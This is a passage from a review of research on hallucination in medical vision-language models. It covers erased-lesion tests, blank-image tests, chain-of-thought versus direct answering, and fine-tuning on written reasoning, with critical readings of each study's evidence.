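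The 43.3% figure is a better estimate of how often answers persist without visible evidence than the 41.1% to 61.6% from the full test, but it depends on 20 images and one specialist for each type of image, and the gastroenterologist is a co-author. In an earlier round with two trainee doctors, the models reported the finding 26% of the time (interval 10% to 42%) on the 10 erasures where neither trainee saw it. More radiologists are still reading the images.

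### Why the models did not report findings on a grey image

Gurram and colleagues also replaced the image with a uniform grey one in 183 of the lesion cases. All nine models reported no finding and asked for a better image every time. This seems to contradict Asadi and colleagues, who found that the models they tested described missing images more than 60% of the time.

The two studies used very different prompts. Gurram and colleagues told the models to report a finding only if it was visible in the image, and allowed them to request a better image if the one provided was too blurred or noisy, or showed the wrong anatomy. Asadi and colleagues used no extra instructions in their main experiment, and their questions implied that there was an image, so any objection from a model had to be unprompted.

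A grey image also differs from no image, because the model still receives visual tokens, though none that look like a scan. In the tests by Lotfinia and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B never answered yes to a question about a finding when given noise or the cat, but it answered yes to 30.5% of these questions when given no image. But a blank image does not always prevent invented answers. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, ten models gave unsupported answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of blank or unrelated images before special training.

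Newer models may also be better at detecting that something is wrong, and most of the nine models here are at least a generation later than those Asadi and colleagues tested. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, a close relative of the Gemini 3 Pro in that study, also responded with a request for a better image every time. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), a test with everyday scenes, three recent open models never explicitly refused to answer when the images were missing. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 spatial questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

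Nobody has varied the prompt, the type of blank and the model separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the difference. The prompt probably matters most, since it specified both what to do with an unusable image and how to do it.

On the erased versions of the same 183 cases, the nine models reported the finding 42.1% to 56.8% of the time. All nine would have passed a blank-image test. Under this prompt, they gave these answers only when the image looked like a scan of the right kind, so the question alone was not enough to produce them. The experiment doesn't identify what in the scan prompted the answers, which could have been the organ, an instrument, the surrounding tissue or a remnant of the lesion. Similarly, in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, training stopped models from answering about blank images, but the remaining errors were on wrong images of the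 same kind as the right one.

### Training on erased lesions

MedScope-4B is Qwen3.5-4B with further training on original, erased, control-edited, lesion-free and degraded images. On the main test, it still reported 9.6% of the erased lesions and was correct on 84.9% of lesion images, about the same as the commercial models. To check that the edited images were responsible, the team trained otherwise similar models without them. Over three runs, the mean ESG was 0.741 with the edited images and 0.279 without. When the team instead added lesion-free images to match the share of "absent" answers in the training data, the ESG was 0.215, so the gain did not come from learning to say "absent" more often.

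An edit detector could still get a high ESG if it learned to answer "absent" when it finds traces of editing on something that looks like a lesion, and to ignore traces elsewhere. The team checked an early version of MedScope-4B for this, using lesions that the model had found in the original image.

| Edit with LaMa | Lesion denied |
|---|---|
| Control edit elsewhere | 4.2% |
| Ring around the intact lesion | 7.7% |
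| Lesion erased, then pasted back | 7.0% |
| Half of the lesion erased | 19.6% |
| Whole lesion erased | 86.7% |

The model's answers mostly followed how much of the lesion was left. When the team used TELEA, an inpainting method they had not used in training, the model denied that there was a lesion in 20.3% of cases after they edited a ring around it, and in 12.6% after they edited another part of the image. Traces of editing therefore probably have some effect on the answers.

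More seriously, the improvement did not carry over to unedited images. The team took 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, each pair from the same video, with a polyp in one frame and none in the other. The natural ESG is the rate of "no polyp" answers on polyp-free frames minus the rate on frames with a polyp. For MedScope-4B it was 86.4% − 62.1%, or 0.243, the same as for Qwen3.5-4B before the extra training. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.466.

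A further experiment separated the effects of the two kinds of training image.

| Added to training | ESG on edited images | Natural ESG on colonoscopy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.210 | 0.214 |
| Edited images | 0.735 | 0.223 |
| Unedited colonoscopy frames | 0.260 | 0.563 |
| Both | 0.744 | 0.505 |

Training on each kind of image improved scores on that kind of test and did little for the other. A high ESG is therefore weak evidence that a model reads images well if it has trained on similar edits, but it may be stronger evidence if it has not. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ranked in the same order on the edited images and on two sets of unedited colonoscopy pairs, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

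Gurram and colleagues then trained another version, MedScope-4B-N, with unedited colonoscopy frames and chest X-rays added. On 116 pairs from a hospital that had supplied no training data, its natural ESG was 0.612, compared with 0.422 for MedScope-4B and 0.526 for Gemini 4 Argon. The lead over Gemini could be due to chance. The added images also made the model more likely to report lesions that had been erased. On a separate set of 316 cases from new sources, MedScope-4B-N reported 22.0% of the erased lesions, compared with 8.3% for MedScope-4B.

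MedScope-4B's low rate on that set is less impressive than it looks, because the model was correct on only 47.6% of the lesion images. It missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax in the set and all 100 in another group of patients. Few of the training questions named pneumothorax, and the answer to at least 80% of those was "absent". Training designed to make the model depend on the image may therefore have taught it a new shortcut, answering from the word in the question. When the team added X-rays from 150 patients with pneumothorax and 150 without, the resulting model, MedScope-4B-P, found 53 of those 100 cases and gave 5 false alarms on 100 X-rays without pneumothorax.

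### Prompts and the reasoning setting

If the models reported erased lesions because they didn't examine the images closely enough, a warning or more reasoning might have helped. Gurram and colleagues tested three of the commercial models under several conditions on 150 of the main-test cases. The table gives the share of erased images on which each model still reported the finding.

| Condition | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
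|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 41.2% | 54.4% | 52.9% |
| Warning that the finding may be absent | 42.6% | 44.1% | 47.1% |
| Warning and four solved examples | 36.8% | 52.9% | 38.2% |
| Highest reasoning setting | 39.7% | 51.5% | 58.8% |
| Highest image resolution | 38.2% | Not run | 51.5% |
| Short prompt, no tools | 52.9% | 38.2% | 66.2% |

The rates range from 36.8% to 66.2%, and no condition brought any model close to MedScope-4B's 7.4% on the same cases. The solved examples, which included an erased image and a control-edited one, helped GPT-6 Astra most, raising its ESG from 0.338 to 0.500.

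The highest reasoning setting made little difference. Across the 68 erased images, Gemini reported one fewer lesion than by default, Claude two fewer and GPT-6 Astra four more. ESG changed from 0.441 to 0.456 for Gemini, from 0.338 to 0.397 for Claude and from 0.338 to 0.324 for GPT-6 Astra. None of these changes was statistically significant. With so few images, the test could have missed an effect of several points in either direction, but the results make a large benefit unlikely.

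This test compared more reasoning with less. The default prompt already told the models to think briefly before each action and let them enlarge parts of the image or adjust its contrast. The short prompt is closer to direct answering, and Claude reported fewer erased lesions with it, while the other two models reported more. But the short prompt also removed the tools, the instruction to report only visible findings and the explicit option to decline, so the differences can't be attributed to reasoning. The scores also cover only the final answers, so it is unknown whether the longer reasoning contained more or fewer false descriptions of the erased lesions.

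## Asking for step-by-step reasoning: comparisons with direct answers

Raising the reasoning setting did little to stop commercial models from reporting erased lesions. In a March 2026 prompting study, Wu and colleagues compared answers given with and without reasoning. Asking for reasoning made the answers worse almost every time.

### Seven models on five benchmarks

Wu and colleagues used VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA, PMC-VQA and OmniMedVQA, and averaged every result over three runs. The table gives the mean accuracy across the five benchmarks.

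| Model | Kind | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med-7B | Medical | 76.42% | 62.09% | −14.33 |
| Lingshu-7B | Medical | 70.41% | 61.87% | −8.54 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General, closed | 72.13% | 67.04% | −5.09 |
| InternVL3-8B | General, open | 63.17% | 58.19% | −4.98 |
| GPT-4o-mini | General, closed | 50.47% | 46.22% | −4.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General, open | 62.43% | 59.10% | −3.33 |
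| Grok-4-fast | General, closed | 58.41% | 57.02% | −1.39 |

CoT was less accurate than direct answering in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was InternVL3-8B on PathVQA, where accuracy rose from 43.49% to 43.57%, effectively a tie. The largest drop was Hulu-Med's on SLAKE, from 87.37% to 63.24%. However, CoT raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on five general benchmarks, which include science questions and mathematical figures.

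If every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, as in many fixed-answer tests, Hulu-Med's hallucination rate rose from 23.6% to 37.9%. But Wu and colleagues did not grade the reasoning the models wrote before answering, so the experiment does not show whether it contained many false statements about the images.

### How a description could spoil an answer

Wu and colleagues blame a "medical perception bottleneck" at the second of their three stages, where the model describes the image in words. In direct answering, the model chooses an answer *A* with probability *P*(*A* | *Q*, *Z*), where *Q* is the question and *Z* the visual tokens. With CoT, it first writes a description *D* with probability *P*(*D* | *Q*, *Z*), then reasons from it, writing the text *R* with probability *P*(*R* | *Q*, *Z*, *D*).

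Suppose a model is asked whether a chest X-ray is abnormal, and the image shows a faint haze at the base of the left lung. The visual tokens may encode enough of the haze to make a direct answer of "yes" more likely. If the model has to describe the lungs first, it may write "the lungs are clear", and the rest of its output, including its answer, is then conditioned on that sentence.

However, the visual tokens remain available while the model reasons, and the formula does not rule out the model returning to them and correcting its description. The explanation therefore holds only if models also rely less on the image as their own text grows, a claim Wu and colleagues take mainly from earlier work.

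Some evidence supports that claim. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) reports that, in a general-purpose reasoning model, less than 4% of the answer tokens' attention went to the image and far more went to the written reasoning. Hallucination rates in the reasoning and in the answer were also strongly correlated (above 0.96). But a hard-to-read image could cause errors in both, so the correlation does not show that one led to the other.

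*Med-StepBench* (2026) has more direct evidence from medical images. Its models judged whether statements matched an image, and they accepted more false statements when the statements came with a written rationale. Rationales written by clinicians misled most of the models more than rationales written by language models did. But even without a rationale, only about half of the statements that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged as false were actually false. Some of the change may therefore be a general shift towards accepting statements, including true ones.

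### Blurred, black and missing images

If CoT depends on a good description, poor images should hurt it more than they hurt direct answering. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B on OmniMedVQA images blurred by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell sharply with CoT but more slowly with direct answering, which still scored fairly well under heavy blur. CoT also lost more accuracy than direct answering when they replaced the image with a black one or removed it.

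They call the resilience of direct answering "pseudo-robustness", because a model that scores well without a usable image must be getting its answers from something other than the image. CoT does rather well by the standard of the image-removal tests, since its answers depended more on the image. This seems to conflict with the claim that reasoning draws a model away from the image, but they can both be true if the image affects the answer mainly through the model's description of it, so that a blurred image leads to a bad description and then to a bad answer.

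Refusals could also explain the result. A model that reasons at length can detect that the image is black and decline to answer, whereas a model limited to a word or phrase will more often guess, and some guesses will be scored as correct. Wu and colleagues do not report refusals separately, so the larger drop under CoT could partly reflect the model refusing to answer, which is better than guessing.

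### Boxes and expert descriptions

Their main test gives the models visual information that the models supposedly fail to perceive on their own. SLAKE is the only one of the five benchmarks with boxes around the relevant regions, so they added the box to the prompt as text. They also added a description of the image written by what they call an expert-level model.

| Model | Prompt | No aid | Description | Description and box |
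|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Direct | 71.91% | 82.00% | 84.35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | CoT | 66.16% | 81.24% | 84.45% |
| InternVL3-8B | Direct | 73.99% | 82.00% | 85.11% |
| InternVL3-8B | CoT | 68.71% | 80.02% | 85.29% |
| Lingshu-7B | Direct | 82.00% | 82.37% | 85.57% |
| Lingshu-7B | CoT | 75.77% | 78.51% | 85.77% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | Direct | 87.37% | 87.56% | 88.50% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | CoT | 63.24% | 71.82% | 77.85% |

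The aids helped CoT more than direct answering in all four models, as the hypothesis predicts, and removed most of the harm from reasoning. With both aids, CoT scored higher than direct answering in three of the models, but only by 0.1 to 0.2 points, or one or two questions in a thousand. With the description alone, it still scored lower in all four.

The aids may also reveal the answer. A box's coordinates nearly answer a question about where the abnormality is, and a description that names the disease answers a question about the diagnosis. With the description, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B both reached exactly 82.00% when answering directly, although they had started two points apart. That could be a coincidence, but it could also be because both models were largely copying from the same text. In that case, CoT would gain more than direct answering only because it started lower.

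Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, measured how much a hint changes a model's answers. Their benchmark pairs 100 images of rare anatomy, such as a hand with six fingers or two kidneys fused into one, with 100 images of typical anatomy. In one test, the prompt said that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, gave the answer that would follow from that, and told the model to answer differently only if it had visual evidence. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on the rare anatomy, where the hint was right, and fell from 80% to 42% on the typical images, where it was wrong.

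Wu and colleagues likewise found that incorrect boxes and descriptions badly hurt CoT performance. This is good evidence that models follow the text they receive, but weaker evidence that their own descriptions caused the original errors. It would help to score questions separately when the description leaves out the answer. If CoT still caught up with direct answering on those questions, copying from the description could not be the reason.

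Rationales from a larger model do not always help. Adjali (2025), in *Towards Better Gastrointestinal Diagnosis*, had Qwen2-VL-72B write rationales for questions about endoscopy images, then trained smaller models to answer with them. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 33 with the rationales and 35 without them on METEOR, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. Adjali suspects that the rationales were too noisy. Adjali trained both versions, so the difference is not due to the prompt alone.

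Some prompting methods check descriptions as part of the reasoning. *MedVCTP* describes a pipeline that extracts visual concepts, reasons from them and then tests the rationale against the image. The pipeline reached 85.8% on SLAKE, a 19.4% improvement over versions without the image check. This supports including the check, but all the versions compared use reasoning, so the result does not show that any of them beats a direct answer.

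### The format of the answer

Wu and colleagues' two prompts also ask for different kinds of answer. The direct prompt asks for a "single word or phrase", which is the style of most reference answers in VQA-RAD and SLAKE. The CoT prompt asks for a final answer in a box but doesn't limit what goes in it. If the reference is "right lung" and the model's box contains "opacity in the right lung", an exact-match scorer will mark it wrong. Wu and colleagues follow the evaluation settings of Hulu-Med's developers and do not explain how they matched answers, so it is hard to tell how much this lowered CoT's measured accuracy.

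Poor perception does not easily explain Hulu-Med's results. Even with the box showing where to look and the description of what is there, its accuracy with CoT was 9.5 points below that of its unaided direct answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that medical models rely more on language habits when they answer directly. But a model trained to give short answers might also give answers that are harder to match when it reasons, which would produce the same scores.

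However, CoT also lowered accuracy for all seven models on PMC-VQA. If the study used the usual four-option format, the wording of the answer should matter much less there.

A text-only study shows how large such effects can be. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) gave the medical model MedGemma-4B 4,183 multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy was 47.6% with the direct prompt and 41.9% with CoT. A more minimal prompt for the answer alone scored 43.0%, so changing the wording lowered accuracy by 4.6 points even without any reasoning. They also cut off every response at 256 tokens and marked it wrong if their program could not find an answer in it, which penalises long responses. When they skipped the written response and took the option letter the model rated most probable, accuracy rose to 51.8%.

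Still, some of the losses were real mistakes. In a case of organophosphate poisoning, the model named the condition and the correct antidote, atropine, but then kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse. With CoT, 750 correct answers became wrong and 512 wrong answers became correct. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) calls a change from correct to wrong a "thinking-induced hallucination". That name is too strong here, because some of the 750 may be correct answers that the program failed to find.

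The simplest remedy is to ask for the same answer format with and without reasoning. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) does this for yes/no questions about general images, requiring a boxed 1 or 0 in both conditions. ProbMed's CoT condition also avoided much of the problem by repeating the original question after the model had described the image, and average accuracy rose in that condition.

### M3CoTBench

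A larger comparison, *M3CoTBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on 1,079 questions, each with its own image. It used language models for grading, so small differences in wording should matter less. The images come from 55 public datasets and cover 24 types of examination, from X-rays to photographs of the eye. GPT-4o drafted the questions and answers, and a doctor reviewed them. The direct prompt asked for the final answer "without any additional output", and the CoT prompt asked for all the intermediate steps followed by the answer.

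CoT lowered accuracy for 15 of the 18 models, by 0.09 to 7.92 points. The average change over all 18 was a loss of about 2.2 points. The table shows nine of the models. The last column is each model's time with CoT divided by its time without it.

| Model | Direct | CoT | Change in points | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 50.00% | 42.08% | −7.92 | 8.37 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 63.81% | 57.65% | −6.16 | 16.68 |
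| Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B | 51.30% | 46.62% | −4.68 | 93.94 |
| MedGemma-27B | 46.06% | 45.46% | −0.60 | 23.71 |
| GPT-5 | 58.76% | 58.29% | −0.47 | 1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.24% | 60.10% | −0.14 | 1.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.77% | 58.11% | +1.34 | 5.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking-30B | 51.95% | 55.47% | +3.52 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking-8B | 48.33% | 52.83% | +4.50 | 2.79 |

Both studies tested Lingshu-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Lingshu lost 8.5 points in one and 7.9 in the other, and Qwen lost 3.3 and 4.7. The studies used different questions, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that strict word matching was not the main cause of these two models' losses.

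The gains of the two Thinking models are weak evidence that CoT prompting helps, because these models reasoned in both conditions. Their developers trained them to reason before every answer, and they do so even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, which is why CoT added little to the 30B model's running time. GPT-5, by contrast, often skipped the steps when the prompt asked for them. Eight models took at least ten times as long with CoT, so they clearly wrote more in that condition, and all eight lost accuracy. Outside the Thinking series, only GPT-4.1 gained accuracy, by 1.34 points, or about 14 questions.

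Jiang and colleagues also compared the models' written steps with reference steps that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted and medical experts corrected. Precision, the share of a model's steps that match the reference, ranged from 36.3% for LLaVA-Med to 65.7% for Lingshu-32B. A step that doesn't match is not necessarily a hallucination, because the reference steps may be incomplete. Direct answers contain no steps, so these figures cannot show whether CoT raises or lowers a hallucination rate.

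The models' step-precision scores raise a difficulty for the perception account. Lingshu-32B had the most precise steps of any model but lost 6.86 points with CoT, while LLaVA-Med had the least precise and lost almost nothing. If bad descriptions were the main cause of the losses, one would expect roughly the reverse. However, LLaVA-Med's accuracy was only 29% to begin with, so it had less to lose.

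The errors that Jiang and colleagues examined by hand fit the account better. For one image of blood cells, the model focused on the shape of the nucleus and neglected the granules around it, which were the defining feature. In later steps, it built a coherent case for the wrong answer.

### Medical questions without images

The strongest evidence for CoT comes from text-only tasks. Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks and added "Let's think step by step" to each question. CoT significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of their comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%, so its error rate fell by about three quarters.

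The tasks come from Med-HALT, a benchmark that tests for false answers about medicine. In some tasks, the model has to notice that a suggested answer is wrong, that none of the options is correct or that the question makes no sense. In others, it has to recall the title or link of a medical paper. Reasoning can plausibly help with the first group because the whole question is in text and the model can check each option against it.

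Kim and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about reasoning from given facts, but it should transfer to image questions only as far as the model reads the image correctly. Other studies are less favourable, even for text. Sadanandan and Behzadan found a loss, and *Med-HEAL* (2026) reports mixed results on questions about patients' notes. In that study, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 76.9% to 78.3% with a "conclusion-first" prompt. If the model did state its conclusion first, the written steps cannot have led to the answer.

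### Thinking modes and hallucination rates

Many recent models have a thinking mode or an adjustable reasoning budget, so researchers can compare reasoning with direct answers without rewording the question. Few studies that do this report a hallucination rate for medical images. Wang and Li found high rates for differential diagnoses, but their result does not isolate the effect of reasoning because the request itself was different.

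Mayer and colleagues come closest to comparing step-by-step reasoning with direct answers. They tested three models at three levels of reasoning effort and measured a "bias rate", the share of rare-anatomy images for which the model gives the answer that would be right for typical anatomy, such as five fingers for a hand with six.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
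| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

Three medical students had an average bias rate of 11.7% on the same images. The models' bias rates barely changed with more reasoning, even when Gemini's reasoning budget grew from 1,024 to 24,576 tokens. The 100 images may be too few to detect a change of a few points, but they are enough to detect one that brought the models close to the students. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5's accuracy on typical anatomy from 78.9% to 84.9%, so reasoning helped where the usual answer was right.

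Mayer and colleagues also prompted GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick to think step by step, or to describe the image in detail and answer only from that description. Neither prompt closed the gap between typical and rare anatomy.

Studies of non-medical questions report hallucination rates more directly. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking models with versions trained to answer without extended reasoning. The thinking models had higher rates of visual hallucination on three visual benchmarks (37.1% against 24.1%, 14.8% against 11.2%, and 20.8% against 17.9%). They had lower rates of "visual neglect" on all three, so they may have been trading one kind of error for another. Their longer responses also gave them more chances to say something false, and the two versions were trained separately, so thinking was not the only difference between them.

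The effect of reasoning also depends on the kind of question. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against a fully specified artificial world, extended thinking cut Claude Opus 4.6's errors on perceptual questions from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its errors on causal questions from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The suggested reason is that a model can find a perceptual answer by reading the context carefully, while predicting what will happen next gives it more opportunity to invent intermediate events. The perceptual gain may not carry over to medical images, which offer no such text to reread.

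In studies that report only accuracy, raising a model's reasoning effort often helps little. GPT-5 scored 25%, 25% and 26% at low, medium and high effort on the difficult cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), although it took more than six times as long at the highest setting. Newer models can show the same pattern on hard visual tasks outside medicine. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to the maximum increased its accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost. Claude Fable 5's accuracy did not improve even at 31 times the cost.

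Reasoning helps more clearly when a case includes several images. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) hid some of the images in each case and measured how much thinking helped. The benefit grew as the models received more of the images, peaking at 8.1 points for GPT-5, 6.5 for GPT-5 mini and 3.7 for GPT-5 nano. Larger Qwen3.5 models also tended to gain more from extra reasoning, but Qwen3-VL models did not gain reliably. This fits a narrower version of the perception account, in which reasoning helps a model combine what it has extracted from the images but not recover what it missed.

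## Fine-tuning on written reasoning: does it remove spurious correlations?

A prompt leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so a model that misdescribes X-rays will probably still do so when asked to reason. Fine-tuning on written reasoning could do more, because each training example can include a correct description of the image. In *When Models Learn to Ask Why*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary step-by-step reasoning is not enough even with this training. They found that medical chain-of-thought models still named many things that were not in the image, and took this as "confirming that conventional sequential reasoning cannot suppress spurious correlations". Their own model, MedCausalX, named fewer. They measured the high hallucination rates but inferred the link to spurious correlations, and their comparison gives that inference little support.

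### How MedCausalX reasons and learns

MedCausalX writes its reasoning in an order that a radiologist might follow: the anatomy (*A*), the pathology found there (*P*) and the diagnosis (*Y*). For an image *I* and a question *q*, the probability of the whole response is

*p*(*A*, *P*, *Y* | *I*, *q*) = *p*(*A* | *I*, *q*) × *p*(*P* | *A*, *I*, *q*) × *p*(*Y* | *A*, *P*, *I*, *q*)

For an X-ray with a pleural effusion on the left, the model would put a box around the base of the left lung, describe the fluid in it and then answer yes. Lin and colleagues call this a causal factorisation, but the equation holds for any three variables in any order. The last term also includes the image, so unless training prevents it, the model could still take a shortcut, such as basing its diagnosis on a chest drain and ignoring what it had written about the lung.

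The training data, called CRMed, has 267,128 examples based on 89,342 images, mostly chest X-rays, CT and MRI. Alongside correct reasoning, it contains deliberate errors:

- Errors of location, in which the box moves by up to 50 pixels or changes size by up to 20%, and the reasoning goes wrong with it.
- Errors of pathology, in which the box is right but the label or description names the wrong finding.

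Each training sequence consists of the image and question, a special "causal" token, reasoning with one of these errors, a "verify" token, correct reasoning and the answer. The model learns from these sequences to write a first analysis, check it and correct it.

Most of these alterations change the annotations, although the team also mentions synthesising images with altered anatomy. They describe the alterations as approximations to real interventions. The area shared by a moved box and the original must exceed 70% of their combined area, so many of the location errors are small. To learn that a chest drain is not evidence of a pneumothorax, a model would need images in which one appears without the other. CRMed probably contains few such images, because the alterations are meant to leave unrelated parts of the image unchanged.

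After supervised training on these sequences, Lin and colleagues apply direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method uses pairs of responses to the same question, one wrong and one corrected, and makes the corrected response more probable relative to the wrong one. A program finds the first step at which the wrong response departs from the reference, so that training can concentrate on the text from there on. The final stage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to a question, and each gets a score:

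advantage = (reward − mean reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable. The reward depends on the answer, the format and the consistency of the reasoning. GPT-4o judges consistency mainly by whether each step follows from the one before, so a coherent account of a finding that isn't in the image could still score well.

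### What the hallucination rates compare

Lin and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the fraction of generated entities that are absent from the image and the reference. The table gives averages over SLAKE, VQA-RAD, PathVQA and PMC-VQA.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | General | 56.9% | 65.0% |
| MedRegA | Medical, no chain of thought | 77.3% | 50.2% |
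| MedCoT | Medical, chain of thought | 76.6% | 51.8% |
| Med-R1 | Medical, chain of thought | 78.4% | 48.5% |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical, chain of thought | 79.1% | 47.1% |
| MedCausalX | Medical, chain of thought | 81.2% | 36.4% |

MedRegA and the three existing chain-of-thought models are within five points of one another, but this is weak evidence that reasoning made little difference, because the models also differ in size and training. MedRegA has 40 billion parameters, while Lin and colleagues list Med-R1 and MedVLM-R1 with a Qwen2.5-VL base of 32 billion, the same as MedCausalX's. They also fine-tuned all three chain-of-thought baselines, but list MedRegA as tested without further training. Size alone has a large effect, since MedCausalX's accuracy was 68.6% with 3 billion parameters and 81.2% with 32 billion. A fair test would compare the same model trained on the same questions with and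 without the written reasoning, but the table doesn't include that comparison.

The three baselines are also poor examples of fine-tuning on written reasoning. In *MedCoT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a rationale, then check it and rewrite it if necessary. A small model of about 256 million parameters read the result along with the image and gave the answer. They trained only the small model, and only on answers. Without the check, accuracy on closed VQA-RAD questions fell from 87.50% to 80.88%. In one case, Gemini's first rationale described fluid in the brain that wasn't there, and the check removed the error. In another, the rationale wrongly described air in the middle of the chest both before and after the check, and the small model's answer was wrong too.

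Med-R1 and MedVLM-R1 learned to reason by reinforcement learning. Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave Med-R1 one reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format and another for choosing the right option, but no example reasoning. They report that MedVLM-R1 uses the same reinforcement learning method, GRPO. MedCausalX has the lowest hallucination rate in the later comparison table. If the baselines kept their original training methods, it is also the only chain-of-thought model there that learned from examples of written reasoning.

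An example from Lai and colleagues shows how written reasoning can accompany a shortcut. The question asks for the abnormality on an abdominal CT scan and offers pneumonia, sinusitis, urinary stones and osteoporosis. Only urinary stones are an abdominal disease, so a model could choose correctly after recognising the body part. Med-R1 generated text describing the abnormality as "not immediately clear" and a large dense mass as a possible sign of stones, then chose the right option.

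Unlike Lin and colleagues, they compared their model with and without reasoning. In the version without reasoning, the model lost the accuracy reward if it wrote anything outside the answer, so it learned to answer directly. They trained each version on one type of image at a time and tested it on all eight. Average accuracy was 69.91% with reasoning and 72.48% without. Direct answers were more accurate on every type except ultrasound, where accuracy was 57.31% with reasoning and 54.43% without. When they trained on one type of question at a time instead, the gap almost disappeared (74.64% with reasoning and 75.22% without). They suspect that the model reasoned as it had learned to on general images and invented details, but they measured only accuracy, not how often it invented details.

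### An entity count does not detect shortcuts

A hallucination rate can't show whether a model relies on spurious correlations. If a model reports a pneumothorax because the image contains a chest drain, and the patient does have a pneumothorax, its rate is 0% because everything it names is real. If another model bases its answer on the edge of the lung, which is the right evidence, but mistakes a fold of skin for a pneumothorax, its rate is 100%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning often describe the image but give the same answer whatever the image shows.

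The format of MedCausalX's responses may also lower its hallucination rate. When asked how many lungs an X-ray showed, it listed the lungs, the heart, the diaphragm and several other structures before answering 2. Such structures are almost certain to be present, so listing them makes any invented findings a smaller share of what the response mentions.

Across the ten other models in the full comparison, the average hallucination rate falls almost in a straight line as average accuracy rises (correlation −0.98). MedRegA and the three chain-of-thought baselines are all within two points of that line, so the chain-of-thought baselines hallucinate about as often as their accuracy would predict. MedCausalX is about 11 points below the line. Either its training reduced false statements by more than it improved the answers, or its format added true statements, which would also lower the rate.

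The team tested the method with parts removed and found large effects on accuracy, location and wording, but reported no hallucination rates, so these tests don't settle the question. On chest X-ray reports, leaving out CRMed lowered region accuracy from 81.12% to 41.20%, and leaving out the special tokens lowered it to 51.20%. On the four question-answering datasets, average accuracy was 73.0% when only accuracy was rewarded and 81.2% when consistency was rewarded equally. Two of the X-ray results are also hard to reconcile, because the model without reinforcement learning and the model with supervised training alone seem to be the same, yet their region accuracies are 63.50% and 58.30%.

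A test on three unfamiliar datasets is better evidence about shortcuts, since a regularity in one dataset may not exist in another. MedVLM-R1 led InternVL-2, a general model, by 19 points on the four original datasets, but both scored about 49% on the new ones. Much of MedVLM-R1's lead may have come from regularities in the original datasets, though it could also have learned medical facts that the new questions didn't require. MedCausalX scored 57.4% on the new datasets, 8 points above InternVL-2, compared with a 21-point lead on the original ones.

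The hallucination rates do support the narrower conclusion that written reasoning alone does not make false statements rare, since about half of the entities the three baselines named had no support. The complete MedCausalX method had a rate 10.7 points lower than its nearest competitor, apparently on the same base model, but more than a third of the entities it named were still unsupported.

### ClinHallu: finding the stage that goes wrong

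Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *ClinHallu* by training one model with and without written reasoning and measuring how often its descriptions of the image were false. They first built a benchmark of 7,031 questions from VQA-RAD, PathVQA and two harder datasets, MedFrameQA and MedXpertQA. Each question has a reference answer and reference reasoning in three stages.

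Visual recognition describes the image, knowledge recall gives the relevant medical facts, and reasoning integration combines the two. For a question about the type of brain scan, the visual stage might describe the fluid as bright. The knowledge stage would add that fluid is bright on a T2-weighted MRI and dark on a T1-weighted one, and the integration stage would identify the scan as T2-weighted.

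A judge model compares each stage of the tested model's output with the reference and the image, and marks the stage as hallucinated or not. Because an early mistake could cause later ones, the tested model receives the reference description before it writes the knowledge stage, and the reference description and knowledge before it writes the reasoning stage. The hallucination rates for these two stages therefore measure how often each fails when the earlier stages are correct, and would probably be higher in ordinary use.

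| Model | Accuracy | Visual hallucination | Knowledge hallucination | Reasoning hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
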